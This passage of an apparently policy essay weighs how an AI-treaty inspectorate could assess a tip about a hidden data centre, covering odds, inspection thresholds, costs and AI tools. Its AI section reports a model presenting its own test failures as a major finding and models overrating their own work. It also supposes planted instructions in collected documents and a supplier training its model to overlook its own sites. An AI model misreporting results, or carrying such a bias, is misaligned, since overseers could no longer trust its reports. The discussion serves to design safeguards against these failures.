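The coordinator can combine the evidence using odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99. For each new piece of evidence, the coordinator multiplies the odds by the evidence's ratio, meaning how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × ratio

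All the ratios in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Ratio in favour of a violation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tip | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Arland's tip | 10 to 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Satellite images | 5 to 1 | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| Trade records | 4 to 1 | 200 to 99 | 67% |

The tip raises the odds of a violation at the mill tenfold, but a violation is still unlikely at that stage because hidden data centres are rare. People can easily forget this when a tip sounds convincing.

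The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If Belmark has 500 disused buildings with a large power connection, 1 per cent implies that about five of them hide AI chips, which is quite a lot. The same evidence gives a probability of only 17 per cent if the starting figure is 0.1 per cent, and 91 per cent if it is 5 per cent. The inspectorate should report a range of results because nobody will know the true starting figure.

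The ratio for the tip is also hard to estimate. It depends on how often Arland sends such tips when they are true and how often when they are false, and a new inspectorate would have no record of either. If Arland would have accused Belmark whether or not the accusation was true, the ratio is close to 1 to 1 and the tip provides almost no evidence.

### When two sources are really one

The multiplication works only if each piece of evidence adds something the earlier ones did not contain. Suppose the trade analysts found a shipment of servers in a commercial database, which got the entry from a freight broker. The coordinator then learns that Arland's informant works for that broker. One false entry could have produced both the tip and the trade record.

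If the trade record adds nothing to the tip, its ratio is 1 to 1 and the probability falls from 67 to 34 per cent. If it adds a little, perhaps because the broker's entry agrees with a customs form, its ratio might be 1.5 to 1, which makes the probability 43 per cent.

Arland's tip might also turn out to be its own analysts' reading of the same commercial images that the inspectorate bought. Only the images and the trade records would then count, and the result would be 17 per cent, the same as if the tip were left out. The inspectorate should always give its decision-makers the result both with the tip (67 per cent) and without it (17 per cent). The difference shows how much of the case depends on Arland's word.

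### Why 67 per cent might justify an inspection

If the inspectorate accused a state whenever it reached 67 per cent, and its figures were accurate, about one accusation in three at that level would be false. An unnecessary inspection does much less damage than a false accusation. Belmark would lose a few days and might have to reveal something about the mill, but the inspection would clear it.

A simple rule compares the two possible mistakes. It is worth acting when the probability is higher than

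harm of acting against an innocent state ÷ (that harm + harm of not acting against a guilty one)

If missing a violation is four times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, the threshold for inspecting is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as failing to make a true one, the threshold for accusing is 90 per cent. Governments would disagree about these weights, so the agreement should set the thresholds before there is a suspect. On these figures, given the tip, the images alone would have been enough to ask for an inspection, but without the tip even the full evidence would fall just short.

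A formal challenge inspection, which one state can demand of another, also requires a state willing to request it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not done so when the suspect has a powerful patron. They propose automatic triggers, so that unusual computing activity leads to an inspection without any government making an accusation. A probability estimate is too easy to dispute to serve as a trigger by itself. A better trigger would be a fact that both sides can check, such as a factory's sale of 10,000 chips that no owner has registered.

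### Questioning Belmark and visiting the mill

The inspectorate should warn Belmark as late as possible. Nvidia's large racks hold 72 chips each, so 10,000 chips fill about 139 racks. Each rack weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, so ten lorries could remove them all in a night or two, much as containers left three Syrian sites soon after the IAEA asked to visit. Before it sends any questions, the inspectorate should order daily images of the mill and have a team ready to travel.

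The letter to Belmark asks what is in the building, who owns it and how much electricity it uses, and requests access within 48 hours. It does not mention Arland. The inspectorate should also show Belmark the commercial images and trade records, since they involve no secret source that needs protecting. Belmark's answer is useful if the inspectorate can test it. If Belmark says the mill is a Bitcoin mine, it can show invoices for the machines and payments from mining, and inspectors can tell a mining machine from an AI server at a glance.

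Belmark might refuse, but innocent states sometimes refuse too, because they have military secrets to protect. If a guilty state is twice as likely to refuse as an innocent one, a refusal raises the probability that Belmark is guilty from 67 to 80 per cent, which is still below the threshold for an accusation. The inspectorate should therefore report that it could not verify what is in the mill, much as the IAEA has reported on Iran.

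If inspectors get in and find thousands of unregistered chips, they can read the serial numbers, and the finding no longer depends on the tip. If they find only steelmaking equipment, how much this clears Belmark depends on how quickly they arrived. If a guilty Belmark had a 10 per cent chance of emptying the building in time, a clean inspection lowers the probability of guilt from 67 to 17 per cent. If weeks of argument about access had raised that chance to 50 per cent, the same result would lower the probability of guilt only to about 50 per cent. An innocent Belmark therefore has a reason to let inspectors in quickly.

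A committee whose members did not collect the evidence makes the finding. It reads the blind judgements, any written dissent and the calculation done without the tip. It should have three possible answers: a violation, no sign of one, or not enough evidence to decide. The third will be common, and the inspectorate needs to be able to report it without seeming to accuse anyone.

### The smallest office that could do this

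The best public basis for estimating the cost per post is still the Swedish plan for the IAEA's imagery unit, whose analysis budget comes to about $108,000 a person. American prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so $200,000 is a reasonable estimate today. It also fits the salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for IAEA and OPCW inspectors, once pensions, allowances and office space are added.

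This table is an estimate that no inspectorate has tested. The image archive is the one costed earlier, with a monthly picture of each of 200 sites. The prices of the other purchases are guesses.

| Item | Size | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery analysts | 4 posts | $0.8 million |
| Trade and open-source analysts | 3 posts | $0.6 million |
| Power and cooling engineers | 2 posts | $0.4 million |
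| Analysts of hardware reports | 2 posts | $0.4 million |
| Registrar and case coordinator | 2 posts | $0.4 million |
| Archive and security staff | 2 posts | $0.4 million |
| Archive images | 2,400 | $0.7 million |
| Images taken to order, including thermal and radar | 200 | $0.5 million |
| Trade data, company registers and translation | – | $0.5 million |
| Computers and secure storage | – | $0.5 million |
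| Total | 15 posts | $5.2 million |

The total excludes inspectors, lawyers and devices in data centres, and the true figure could easily be twice as high. It is still tiny beside the industry's spending. According to Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, about 7,000 times the office's yearly budget.

Every specialism has at least two people, so that a second specialist can check each judgement. Collecting open sources should take little staff time, since Krawec reports that IAEA analysts spend only five minutes to an hour a day checking the items their system collects. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a public version of such a system for AI now, without waiting for a treaty. An inspectorate could start from that version and keep its own copy.

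Image analysis will limit how many tips the office can handle. At the Swedish plan's pace, four analysts can do about 145 tasks a year. If half their time goes to routine monitoring, about 72 tasks remain. Each tip takes six tasks, one for the site in the tip and five for the known sites, so the office could handle twelve tips a year, or six if two analysts examine every site separately. A government could deliberately use up this capacity by sending one false tip a month.

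The office could buy some of the work instead. In *Work with our experts*, Epoch AI offers to monitor data centres for clients, including sites that its survey does not yet cover. But according to the same page, OpenAI commissioned one of Epoch's benchmarks, so the inspectorate would have to ask any supplier which inspected companies also pay it.

Salaries are a more lasting problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million, and say the OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits employment to seven years. Most posts in this office need people who understand cooling, customs data or satellite images, so the office can avoid competing for the most expensive engineers. The two staff who analyse hardware reports will be the hardest to keep.

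### Could AI models do some of the analysis?

An office of fifteen would have an obvious use for AI models, and there is some direct evidence of how well they do this kind of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent on Epoch's marking scheme and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent.

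"Contractor" may be a modest standard, because a job notice from Epoch AI describes its contract data work as entry-level and part-time, at $30 to $40 an hour. But the work includes processing satellite images and permits, which is much of what an inspectorate's junior analysts would do.

In an earlier round of tests in October, the models had 11 tasks in five areas, one of them research on AI data centres, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, had its own workspace, and got one attempt without human help. An inspectorate could let a model try several times and have a person correct it, so these results probably understate how useful the models would be. They could also overstate it, because the operators of the data centres Epoch studied were not trying to deceive anyone.

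*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. An inspectorate's model could make the same mistake with a failed download, and report that 22 per cent of a state's chips had stopped sending data.

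Models also judge their own work poorly. In the November tests they ranked their own output above better work by people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a new training method, and the best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the improvement that human researchers had made. The article's subtitle says that AI "will claim otherwise". An inspectorate should not let a model settle its own disagreement with an analyst.

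The models are best at well-defined work. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. An inspectorate could use models to compare each month's images with the previous month's, match serial numbers, translate documents and suggest explanations that the coordinator had missed.

AI models could also reduce the work of blind analysis. A model can examine fifty known sites as easily as five, and it can start each case with no information carried over from the last. But if newspapers reported the accusation before the model's training ended, its training data may include the answer that its users are trying to hide from it. Five readings by one model are also worth little more than one, because they are all subject to the same weaknesses. A state that knew which model the office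 used could test disguises against it in advance, or plant instructions to the model in documents that the state expected the office to collect.

### Relying on the companies under inspection

The strongest models come from companies whose data centres the inspectorate would have to check. If the inspectorate uses one of these models over the internet, the company running it can learn from the questions which sites are under suspicion. The company can also change the model without notice or stop supplying it. It could train the model to overlook the company's own sites, and the inspectorate would find that very hard to detect by reading the answers.

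Open-weight models avoid some of this, because the inspectorate can download them and run them offline. It can also keep one version for years, so a later review can repeat the analysis exactly. But these models perform worse. In Epoch's October tests, they struggled even with well-defined tasks, and Mantell and Stewart report that the best of them is six or seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If the gap is similar for data-centre analysis, which nobody has shown, an open model could match November's results by the middle of 2027, soon enough for an inspectorate that takes years to set up.

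But the leading open models are Chinese, so the inspectorate would be replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones. Downloading a model removes the supplier's control over access but not any bias from its training. The office should therefore give the same case to an American and a Chinese model, and regularly test both on known sites, including some that belong to each model's maker. If a model misses its maker's data centres more often than other companies', the office should stop using it. People must still be able to reach the finding from the original images and records, without citing a model's output.

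### Should an inspectorate refuse tips?

An inspectorate could avoid much of this work by refusing all tips. No government could then choose the inspectorate's targets or waste its time with false accusations. Belmark could not dismiss a finding as coming from Arland, and Russia's complaint that intelligence services use the IAEA to check their own reports would not apply.

The best argument for refusing tips is that even true ones can produce an unfair record. Suppose Belmark and one of Arland's allies each hide a data centre. Arland reports Belmark but not its ally. The inspectorate investigates honestly and correctly finds Belmark in violation, while the ally's data centre goes undetected. After ten years of such cases, the inspectorate could have served Arland's interests even if every finding was true.

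The argument for accepting tips is that the inspectorate would otherwise miss violations. Governments, defectors or exiles pointed to most of the hidden nuclear sites that the IAEA later confirmed, including Syria's reactor. In the example, the office has 72 spare imagery tasks a year, so it would need about seven years to look at each of Belmark's 500 disused buildings once. Arland's tip raises the chance that a particular building is worth the effort from one in a hundred to about one in eleven.

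Refusing tips would also be difficult in practice. Arland could give the story to a newspaper, and the inspectorate's open-source analysts would read it there. They would then have the accusation without knowing who made it or being able to ask what it was based on. An exile group made Natanz public in much the same way.

Insiders could provide leads that do not depend on a government. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests paying whistleblowers, as American financial regulators do. In that scheme, a whistleblower receives 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and three people shared $83 million after exposing the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money in 2016. Rewards on that scale would also attract false tips, and a determined state could stop its engineers from contacting the inspectorate. Regular private interviews would give staff a safer opportunity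 to speak.

On balance, an inspectorate should accept tips but never base a finding on one alone. It should record how each government's tips turned out, and publish how many tips it receives and how many it confirms. To reduce the bias towards Arland's rivals, it should reserve part of its imagery work for sites that its own analysts choose, including some in the countries that send the most tips.
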